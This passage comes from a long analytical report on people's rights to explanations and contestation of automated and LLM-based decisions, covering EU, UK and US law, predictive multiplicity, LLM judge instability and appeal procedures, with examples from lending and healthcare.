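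This arrangement partly addresses the Vienna court's concern about false information, because someone other than the company can compare the explanation with the actual formula. It also allows for legitimate secrecy. Publishing every rule of a fraud detector would help people evade it. That argument is weaker for a credit score, since a borrower who learns that arrears count against her and starts paying on time is doing what the lender wants.

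But the affected person depends on the authority having the time and skill to make the comparison, and needs persistence to get that far. CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and it still left the Vienna court to decide what the company had to tell her.

### When a score is a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK the contract. Her right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet therefore depends on treating its score as a decision. The Vienna case was on hold while the Court of Justice of the EU settled that point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling.

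A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving her score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court saw a risk of "a lacuna in legal protection" if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision.

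This is why the Court counted a score on which the lender "draws strongly" as a decision in itself, so both the bureau and the lender have duties, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Michalsons, it sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law covered the scoring.

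The ruling closes the gap that left OQ with nobody to ask, but its test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, which applicants cannot see. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may fall outside the ruling, and a refused applicant would have to take the lender's word that it does so. The same uncertainty arises inside Ms Varga's bank if a loan officer signs off the evaluator's verdicts. If the officer hardly ever departs from them, the Court's reasoning suggests that the verdict is the real decision, though the ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another.

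### A possible change to Article 22

EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to the European Commission's plan to turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of conditions. The first draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, seemed to drop the plan, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

By May 2026 the member states had reopened the article. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again worded it as a right, but appears to have kept another part of the Commission's plan, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter to lenders, because a bank that employs loan officers can hardly argue today that it has no alternative to automation.

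The Commission had wanted to let companies refuse, or charge for, requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A lender might have tried to use this against a borrower collecting material for a dispute, even though the Court of Justice regards contesting a decision as the main purpose of the explanation. The May draft instead required the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation.

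None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February, and Parliament and the member states can negotiate only after that. In the meantime, the existing Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court has interpreted them.

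### Three other sets of rules

The AI Act, British law and American law give affected people similar rights, but differ in which decisions they cover and how much they require.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of no use to borrowers before December 2027 |
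| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond and contest it, and human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, whether by people or machines | The specific main reasons | In force |

Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help Ms Varga most if a loan officer had signed her refusal. It applies only if EU law does not already give her a right to an explanation and she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would then have to explain the evaluator's role and the main basis for the decision. Article 86 does not mention principles "actually applied", so courts may or may not read that standard into it.

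The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The article is outside the chapter of the Act that the EU postponed, but it relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* confirms that the postponement lasts until December 2027 for credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert reports that the political agreement of May 2026 also set fixed dates for a related duty in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. Without that notice, many people would not know there was a system to ask about.

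The United Kingdom has changed its rules in the direction the Commission proposed. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may generally automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in the table. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Act requires "information about" the decision but does not specify how much. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but do not have to follow it.

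American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and must either include its reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. A notice to Ms Varga might list "delinquent past or present credit obligations" and "length of employment". If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute its accuracy. This may be the most useful part of the notice for someone whose payment was recorded wrongly.

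The American duty has two advantages over the European one. It applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, so nobody has to establish how much a loan officer contributed, and the applicant does not have to know that an algorithm was involved. But the reasons it requires tell the applicant little. According to the official commentary on the rules, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The commentary also lets lenders select the reasons in more than one way, such as by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice of comparison hardly matters with three inputs, because the notice can list them all, but with 21 it can determine which four the applicant reads about.

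### What a lender could truthfully say about an LLM

The American commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so lenders in both the US and Europe must truthfully state what led to a decision. A bank that uses a formula can find those factors by looking at it. If an LLM evaluator refused Ms Varga, the bank would know less about what led to the refusal.

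The bank can describe the procedure: which documents it gave the model, what it instructed the model to do, which version it used, and whether an employee looked at the result. The principles are harder to state, because the bank's instruction about serious risk shows only what it intended, and the evaluator's rationale may not faithfully describe how it reached its result. The bank can truthfully report the reasons the model gave, but those might not be the reasons the person was refused.

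The judgment entitles Ms Varga to understand which of her data the bank used, but even listing them is difficult because "used" is ambiguous. It could mean all the data the model processed, which is everything in the file, including her surname and her spelling, or only the data that influenced the result, which the bank can identify only by testing.

The bank can, however, run the file again with changes, which produces the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested might be enough. With invented figures, an honest letter could read:

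> We gave your application, credit record and letter to a language model. We told it to refuse where the record suggests a serious risk of missed payments, and to take account of any convincing explanation. It recommended refusal, and no employee reviewed that recommendation. We have since run your file unchanged 20 more times, and the model recommended approval once. With one missed payment instead of two, it recommended approval 18 times. With a letter from your former employer added, it recommended approval 3 times.

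The bank can verify every sentence of the letter if it still has the same version of the model. The letter would draw Ms Varga's attention to the number of missed payments and save her a week spent obtaining a document that would make little difference. In it, the bank also admits that chance plays a small part. If the unchanged file had passed 8 times out of 20, the bank would have to admit that too, and she would have a strong argument that it had applied no consistent principle to her.

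Whether such a letter meets the legal standard is debatable. The Court accepted that a statement of how different data would have changed the result could be sufficiently transparent for profiling like CK's. But the letter reports how the model behaves, not why, and someone could object that "principles actually applied" must mean more than a record of experiments. The tests also cover only the changes the bank thought of, so a bank that never varied the surname could send a truthful letter that does not reveal discrimination based on surnames.

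If a court found the letter inadequate, the bank could not argue in its defence that language models are complicated, because the Court of Justice has already rejected complexity as an excuse. The bank would have to change how it decides. It could have the LLM extract facts and apply a published formula to them, or have a loan officer decide on grounds that she can state herself. That change seems reasonable for credit, where formulas work well. It would be harder for an organisation that uses LLMs because no formula exists for the judgment it has to make.

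### Patients whom no decision names

All these rights start from a decision about a particular person, but some automated risk evaluations affect people without one. Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads scans for signs of cancer. It uses an LLM evaluator to assess the product from its documentation, and the evaluator rates it low-risk, so the hospital skips a trial on its own patients. The software misses tumours more often in women with dense breast tissue, and one of them, Ms Osei, is wrongly told she doesn't have cancer.

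The affected person cannot use Article 15 of the GDPR to have the rating explained, even though it influenced what happened to her. The evaluator processed the product's documentation and none of her data, and it made no decision about her. British law starts from the same position, and the American duty to explain concerns credit.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not help her either, because it covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, and diagnostic software generally falls under the separate rules for medical devices. A doctor who relied on the software can explain the diagnosis to her, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of how the software read her scan would not include the rating that led the hospital to trust it.

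Ms Osei's lawyer might try to extend the SCHUFA ruling, since the hospital drew strongly on the evaluator's output, as the lender did on OQ's score, and this left a similar gap in protection. But the argument would need a different law, because SCHUFA had calculated a probability about OQ from OQ's own data, while the evaluator's rating was not about Ms Osei and did not depend on her data.

A patient can sue once she has been harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and it lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant has made a plausible case. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. However, the manufacturer may never have seen the hospital's evaluation, and a patient who does not know that the software performs worse for people like her has no reason to sue.

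It isn't obvious that each patient should have a right to an explanation of the rating. The hospital may scan 30,000 people a year, and all of them would receive the same explanation. Similarly, patients cannot demand a personal account of why the European Medicines Agency recommended approving a drug they take, but the agency publishes its assessment, including the trial results, and doctors and patient groups can criticise it before any particular patient is harmed.

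A hospital could do the same with an LLM's risk rating by publishing the instructions and evidence the model was given, its verdict, and the name of the person who accepted that verdict. Ms Osei's first question, "why me?", would still have no answer, because nobody had considered her individually. But she or a patients' organisation could instead ask whether the evaluation had covered women with dense breast tissue, and who had decided that the software was safe to use without testing it on them.

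## Contestability: how a person can show that a decision is wrong

A truthful letter would tell Ms Varga what led the bank to refuse her, but to get the refusal reversed, she has to show that it was wrong. Most research on explaining automated decisions has instead looked at how people can get a better decision next time.

### Recourse, justification and contestability

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a better decision next time. This advice assumes that the present decision is correct. If the bank advises Ms Varga to reduce her debts, she may spend a year doing so when the real problem was that her record wrongly showed a missed payment. Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns whether the system as a whole is reliable, fair and lawful enough for the bank to use on anyone. The bank has to establish that with the help of experts.

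Contestability concerns one past decision that the person suspects is wrong. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that she can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked", and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revoking it. She bears the burden of finding the error, and the bank may prefer that she not find it. She also needs different facts than she would for recourse. Proof that her ethnicity affected the result might win her case, even though knowing this is useless for recourse because she cannot change her ethnicity.

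Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for such information. It meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review of the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the triggering standard, so a decision can be contestable in their sense and still be upheld on review.

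*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses "contestability" much more broadly. It defines a contestable system as one that is "open and responsive to human intervention throughout" its life, including during design. It draws five features and six practices from a review of the literature. These include a second, independent system that flags disagreements for human review, controls that let staff override a decision, tools for outside scrutiny, and a say for affected people in the choice of data and model. The paper also calls for explanations to give reasons why the decision is a good one, which makes justification part of contestability.

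Unlike the narrow definition, the broad one covers patients like Ms Osei, whom no automated decision named. They could use it to dispute the rating that led a hospital to trust its software. But the narrow definition demands more in Ms Varga's case, because a bank could satisfy the broad one by holding workshops, publishing documentation and appointing an oversight board without giving her anything she could use to challenge the bank's refusal.

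### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Mr Novak asks another bank for a loan. Its model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends if the estimate is above 0.70. The estimate for Mr Novak is 0.66, so the bank refuses the loan.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define several ways in which such a refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards. They compare three decisions:

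- Judged by the outcome, the bank should lend to Mr Novak if he would in fact repay.
- Judged by the evidence, it should lend if p(x) > 0.70, where x is his true record and p(x) is the real probability that someone with that record repays.
- In practice, it lends if p̂(x̃) > 0.70, where x̃ is the record the bank holds and p̂ is its model's estimate.

The refusal is normatively contestable if he would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if his true record puts him above 0.70. Suppose the bank refuses 100 applicants whose true chance of repaying is 66%. About 66 of them would have repaid, so their refusals are normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable. Nobody can tell in advance which 66 they are, which is why most practical disputes are about the evidence.

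Two weaker claims are about people like Mr Novak rather than about him. His refusal is "somewhere contestable" if, on the evidence, the model would make the wrong decision for at least one possible applicant with a similar record. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate for such an applicant is wrong, even if the error doesn't change the decision.

All of this takes the bank's aims and its cut-off as given. Someone who thinks 0.70 is too strict has a complaint about the bank's policy.

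### Why standard explanations prove too little

In 2018, Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could contest a decision by comparing its explanation with their own sense of what should matter. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea in the most favourable case, where the person's intuition is correct.

A decision tree was trained on the German credit data, and the refused applicant who came closest to approval had asked for 1,344. The model would have approved this person for 1,382, which is 38 more. The tree was deliberately crude, with 68% accuracy on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

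The applicant seems to have a strong complaint, since two nearly identical requests should get the same answer. If that is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval of the request for 1,382.

The paper supports this with a small artificial model with one input and a cut-off of 0.50. In such a case, an applicant whose true chance of repayment is 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank rightly refuses. A very similar applicant whose true chance is 26% gets an estimate of 52%, and the bank wrongly approves. The refused applicant can correctly point out the inconsistency, but fixing it would mean refusing the other applicant too.

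LIME supports a weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it showed that asking for more money raised the estimated chance of repayment, when most people would expect the opposite. If that expectation is correct, and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, then some estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. But a badly wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the cut-off is 50%, an applicant whose true chance is 60% gets the same decision when the estimate is 80%.

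Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, finds conditions that are enough to determine the model's output for nearly all similar cases. In the German data, one such set of conditions, a poor current account and a loan of more than 31 months, led to refusal. A person might believe that good savings are enough to justify a loan of that length. If they are right, and enough similar applicants meet both sets of conditions, the model must be wrong about some of them.

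The paper's conclusion needs a qualification, because its counterexample is a person whom the intuitive rule doesn't cover. If the rule is correct and covers the applicant, then his own refusal is wrong, not just that of someone with a similar case. But he could have argued this knowing only his savings and the refusal, so the anchor adds nothing to his argument. He still lacks proof that the rule is correct, and no description of the model can provide it.

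Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such conflicts don't justify overturning a decision, because almost every model is wrong about some people. The conflicts may still be enough to trigger a review in Huang and Grote's sense. For example, if an applicant finds that asking for more money improves their result under a bank's model, the bank ought to review their case.

### When equally good models disagree

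Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One comes from models the bank did not use. Anyone who builds a scoring model makes choices with no single right answer, such as which past loans to hold back for testing or which random number starts the fitting. Other choices would have produced models of about the same accuracy. When such models give conflicting predictions about the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity.

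Models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for many people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), using data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

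Suppose Mr Novak's bank builds ten equally good models, and four of them would grant his loan. If lending to him is right on the evidence, the six models that refuse are wrong. If refusing is right, the four that grant are wrong. Whichever it is, the share of models that are wrong about him is at least

min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

This 40% is the chance that a model drawn at random from the equally good ones would decide his case wrongly, with his record and the right answer held fixed. It differs from the chance that he will default, which the bank's own model puts at 34%, and from the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusing him is right, 40% of draws would produce a model that decides his case wrongly, but the bank's draw did not.

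The bound is also the same whether most models agree or disagree with the decision a person received. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant whom the other nine would accept. His bound is min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1, the same as for an applicant whom nine models refuse and one accepts, but the first applicant has the stronger complaint. A refused applicant should therefore ask for both the bound and the number of models that would have accepted him.

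Ten models are also too few. A count of four out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%, and the estimated bound tends to be too low. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same formula, which they call the conflict ratio, and investigate how to calculate it. On an artificial dataset with known true ratios, 10,000 decision trees fitted to the same training data missed much of the conflict, while 200 trees, each fitted to a fresh random sample of those data, gave ratios close to the true ones. Tests with 253 models on American census data supported the same conclusion. Fitting hundreds of models this small takes only modest computing power.

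However, their definition of "comparable" includes any model up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. On the census data, a model with 68% accuracy therefore counts as comparable to one with 78%. A bank could fairly reply that these models are not equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only models that come from the same selection process and meet the same performance standard.

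Accuracy limits how often models can disagree. Two models that each classify 90% of people correctly can disagree on at most 20% of them, because they disagree only where exactly one is wrong. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) derives a more general lower bound on the average consistency of such models.

A split of six to four doesn't by itself justify reversing the refusal, because it undermines confidence in lending as much as confidence in refusing. The bank could average the ten scores, get 0.68, and refuse again with better support. To win on this ground alone, Mr Novak would need a rule that doubtful cases go to the applicant, and the theorem doesn't provide one. The split is still a good reason for a review. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical images, similarly recommends combining several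 models and deferring to a human expert where they don't agree enough.

The law offers him little help so far. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) find a gap between Canadian anti-discrimination law and the harm that an arbitrary choice of model can do. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act could fill part of such a gap, because it asks developers to document accuracy for "specific persons". But the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer might comply by reporting accuracy only for groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues also accept that giving deployers a tool to check every individual would go beyond deployers' present duties.

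### Wrong data in the file

Mr Novak asks for a copy of his data and finds that the bank recorded his income too low. He sends his payslips. With the correct figure, the same model gives him 0.74, which is above the cut-off.

This is much stronger evidence than the split between models. If the model decides correctly when it has the right data, and the right data lead to approval, then the refusal was wrong on the evidence. The argument assumes that the model is correct, but the bank can hardly deny that while it relies on the model to refuse other people.

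The assumption is in tension with the argument from multiplicity, which gives reason to doubt the model that Mr Novak now relies on. He can use both only as alternatives. If the bank trusts its model, it should lend to him, and if it doesn't, it should not have refused him without a closer look.

To make this argument, a person has to know what information the bank holds about them and how the correct figure would affect the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results.

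A counterfactual chosen by the bank may not reveal such an error, as could happen in Ms Varga's case. Huang and Grote think it is simpler to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

### Evidence the model never saw

Suppose the recorded income was right and the score of 0.66 stands. Mr Novak has paid his rent on time for six years, including five months when he was out of work, and his landlord confirms it in writing. The model has no input for rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the decision. The refusal may therefore have been right given the bank's inputs but wrong when his rent history is considered.

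They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that a bank with ideal estimates makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it has more information.

The proof works for a cut-off of 0.50 but fails for some others, including Mr Novak's. Suppose 72% of a group of applicants would repay. The bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 28%. New information then splits the group into two halves. In the first, 84% would repay, and in the second, 60%. The bank now refuses the second half, so it is wrong about 16% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 38% of the whole group.

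More information has led to more wrong decisions because a cut-off of 0.70 is not meant to minimise the number of errors. It makes sense if an unpaid loan costs the bank 7/3 times as much as turning away a good borrower. With those weights, the new information reduces the average cost by about a quarter. The bank therefore has a good reason to consider new evidence, but that reason is to reduce its losses, not to wrongly refuse fewer people.

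The landlord's letter is also hard to weigh, because the bank has no model that includes rent. Mr Novak has to argue that six years of payments raise his chances by at least four points, and somebody at the bank has to judge the argument. Applicants also choose what to send. Those with poor rent records will leave them out, so the bank cannot treat a good record as if it had asked every applicant for one. Freiesleben and colleagues expect negotiation in such cases, and think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain.

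### What contesting costs the bank

The bank would have to fit extra models, answer what-if queries that might expose its method, and read whatever people send. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge these burdens but reply that without such evidence the legal right to contest an automated decision may have no practical effect, and that a deployer that cannot support contestation should perhaps not automate. Their reply is more persuasive for corrected data, which take little work to handle, than for a study of hundreds of models after every refusal. However, a lender could do that study once, store the models, and run each applicant's data through them.

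Their argument also assumes that both sides want an accurate decision. A bank loses only the interest when it turns away a good borrower, so it may care less about this mistake than its stated aims imply. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when interests conflict.

### Counterfactuals as proof of discrimination

Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside. Their standard is the true probability of repayment given a person's record. That probability can reflect past discrimination, so a model could match it perfectly and still treat people unfairly.

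This omission matters for their verdict on counterfactuals. Suppose Mr Novak's true chance of repaying is 0.66, so that the refusal is right on the evidence, but the bank's model would have approved him with a local surname. That counterfactual shows that the bank gave weight to something it isn't allowed to use, not that it misjudged his chances. Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual can be sufficient grounds for demanding that the bank revoke the decision.

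The fact a person uses to contest a decision need not describe the smallest change that would have reversed the result, or the main reason for it. In the paper's example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer who tells him only about the experience has told the truth, but Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact about ethnicity, provided that the employer is not allowed to use ethnicity and the effect is robust enough to justify a review.

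One counterfactual is not always enough to show that a decision is wrong. Kyle Behm, an American whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have had to show first that a better test result would have got him an interview, and then that his bipolar disorder explained the result and had little to do with the work. One person's counterfactual also does not prove discrimination against a group. If a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, changing the surname may not change its output.

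Finding the right counterfactual is the harder problem. An employer's model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her ethnicity or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Someone can discover this only by testing both changes together. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to test, and five give 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

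Another of Huang and Grote's examples shows the limits of counterfactuals in cases that don't involve discrimination. A model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and it would not have done so if he weren't a vegan. Iron deficiency links veganism to fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can fairly say that the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue, so the prediction may be right for a different reason. Showing that the model's reason doesn't apply is enough to ask for a review, but it would be unwise for Yaojun to conclude that the prediction is wrong.

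### Letting the person choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose that the affected person should choose which counterfactuals to see, because the deployer has an interest in that choice. Each person would get a limited number of queries to the model. Behm could have tested his suspicion about the personality test, and any suspicion about his ethnicity, rather than having to accept the true but useless statement that a doctorate would have got him the job.

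The limit protects other people's data and the deployer's secrets, since anyone with unlimited queries could reconstruct much of the model. It also means people can waste their queries, because many would not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of his habits matters. Huang and Grote therefore take up Vredenburgh's proposal of expert helpers, but they do not settle how much cost is reasonable.

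*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar proposal in more detail. A person could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision and would get 50 queries on the model version that made it. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover the usual protected characteristics, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. If changing something that should not matter reversed the outcome or, for example, moved the person by more than 15 percentile points, the person would have grounds for an appeal. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, which it might be able to do.

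In Stewart's illustration, a hiring system with a cut-off of 0.60 gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. An employer might cheat by making the test version of its system behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions tests, so Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced checks.

Stewart also reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved disputes, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost. Stewart acknowledges that these figures do little to show whether access to evidence caused the successes. Lawyers seldom take cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence.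 One researcher coded all the disputes and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, which successful claimants are more likely to have done.

### Contesting an LLM's verdict

Freiesleben and colleagues wrote about models that predict an outcome from a fixed list of inputs. Applying their three kinds of evidence to LLM evaluators is an inference, though recent measurements support parts of it.

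An LLM may judge the same file differently from one run to the next, unlike a fitted scoring model. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, twice with identical settings and randomness set to zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes switched among win, tie and loss. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran a Gemini judge ten times on 50 pairs of answers and found less variation, with unanimous verdicts on 80% of the pairs.

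*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is closer to Mr Novak's situation. Priest instructed LLMs to keep every fact while rewriting 1,000 complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles. The styles suggested writers from different places and of different ages, education levels and social classes. In separate calls, LLMs then decided whether each customer should get money.

| Source | What varied | Verdicts that differed |
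|---|---|---|
| Yorke | Nothing | 21.2% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Nothing | 6.4% |
| Priest | Writing style, GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% |
| Priest | Writing style, GPT-5-mini | 6.3% |
| Yorke | Criteria that put accuracy first | 26.9% |
| Yorke | Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 38.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Yorke's outcomes include ties, which make a change easier, while Priest's are either money or no money. The figures for changed criteria and changed models also include the variation found in unchanged runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) allowed for this variation by using 25 LLM judges' agreement with themselves as a baseline, and found that rewording a request still reduced agreement on all four of its tasks.

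The bound on error applies most convincingly to repeated runs of the same model. If 8 of 20 runs on Mr Novak's unchanged file recommend approval, at least 40% of the runs must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Because every run used the same model and instructions, the bank also cannot argue that the run it acted on was better than the others, as it might with two different models.

The extension is weaker for different wordings, since a bank that changes its instructions may be changing its policy. It is weakest for different LLMs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76% of the time. Such disagreement counts against a bank only if the models are equally good at this task, and lenders rarely have enough past results to show that. If the question is whether a letter is "convincing", there may be no right answer,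 and Mr Novak's complaint would then be that the bank decided his case by chance.

Instability also weakens counterfactuals as proof of discrimination. One changed verdict after a change of surname proves that the surname mattered when the system is a fixed formula, but may be noise when it is an LLM. In Priest's study, styles that suggested older, better educated or wealthier writers did slightly better on average, but every gap was under half a percentage point. Far more complaints, 14.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 22.9% with GPT-5-mini, had mixed results across the 36 styles. Some rewrites had altered a fact, but the instability remained when Priest excluded those that two other LLMs had flagged.

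If an unchanged file has a one in twenty chance of a different verdict, a person who makes 50 single queries will see at least one change 92% of the time, even if none of their edits has any effect. They can guard against this by running both versions of the file repeatedly. If the original passes once in 20 runs and the version with a local surname passes 12 times in 20, chance is a very poor explanation, but if the second version passes only 3 times, chance could easily explain the difference. Each comparison of this size takes 40 queries, so a limit of 50 allows only one, and query limits that suit a scoring model are too low for an LLM.

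With an LLM, the bank can handle corrected data much as before, except that it has to compare how often the original and corrected versions pass. Its handling of evidence for overruling a decision changes more, because an LLM has no fixed list of inputs. The bank can add the landlord's letter to the file and run the model again, which it could not do with a formula. But the new result is not a measured probability, and adding any document might change it. An applicant could also write the letter himself to suit the model. A loan officer should therefore check that the letter is genuine and decide how much weight to give it.

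Repeated runs could help the bank find doubtful cases before anyone complains. Yorke found that rerunning the judge with nothing changed altered 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. A bank could run each file five times and send it to a loan officer if the five results differ. If the runs are independent, this would catch 91% of files with a 40% chance of approval on each run.

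However, consistency is a poor guide to correctness. When Yorke's judge had to return only a label, without reasoning first, its outcomes changed in only 5.6% of reruns. But they differed from the original setup's outcomes in 41.6% of cases, mostly because the judge called more ties. Similarly, five identical refusals would not reveal an error in Mr Novak's income figure, since every run would use the same wrong figure.

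## What happens when people object

Suppose Ms Varga's previous lender confirms in writing that it had agreed to postpone the payment. The letter is good evidence, but it will help her only if someone at the bank is required to read it, has the authority to reverse the refusal, and does so while she still needs the loan.

### The parts of an appeal procedure

For her objection to succeed, and to help anyone else, the procedure needs eight parts:

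- Notice: she learns that the bank has made a decision and that she can object to it.
- Reasons: she knows enough about the decision to see what to dispute.
- Time: she has long enough to collect evidence, and the bank has a deadline for its answer.
- Help: someone can advise her and argue for her if she can't do it herself.
- A reviewer with authority and independence: this person can change the decision and has no interest in confirming it.
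- Suspension: the harm stops while the review is under way.
- Remedy: if she wins, the bank puts her, as far as possible, where she would have been without the error.
- Correction for others: the bank looks for the same error in other people's files.

One missing part of the objection process can make the rest useless, as when someone never receives the notice and so never reaches an excellent reviewer. How much each part matters also depends on the decision. Suspending a decision during review is hardly practical when a bank refuses a loan, since the bank would have to lend the money provisionally. It matters more when an authority is collecting a disputed debt, because collection can ruin the person before the appeal ends.

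Stewart adds that the reviewer needs published standards for what counts as a successful objection, since otherwise the result depends on the reviewer's discretion. The law must also recognise the complaint. In six of the legal disputes Stewart reviewed, people suing online platforms had full evidence of how the algorithm worked but lost because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

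Lawmakers can prescribe the parts of an appeal in detail or leave them to the deployer. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, and describe four models of it that vary in two ways. The law can set rules, which fix the steps in advance, or standards, which state a general aim. It can also concentrate on procedure or give people substantive rights, which determine when they should win. For a refused loan, the four models might look like this:

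| | Procedure | Substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A second officer must reread the file within 30 days | The bank must reverse any refusal that depended on wrong data |
| Standard | The bank must give the applicant a fair chance to contest | The bank must reverse any unreasonable refusal |

Kaminski and Urban compare four existing schemes, including the GDPR's right to contest and the American Fair Credit Billing Act. The GDPR specifies little about how a review should work. The Act gives cardholders 60 days to dispute a charge and the card company at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. The company may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A cardholder can rely on these rules without a lawyer, but they work partly because there are only a few kinds of billing error. A similar rule would suit Ms Varga's postponed payment, but it would be hard to write one for an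 LLM evaluator's assessment that her letter was unconvincing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), explains how objections failed.

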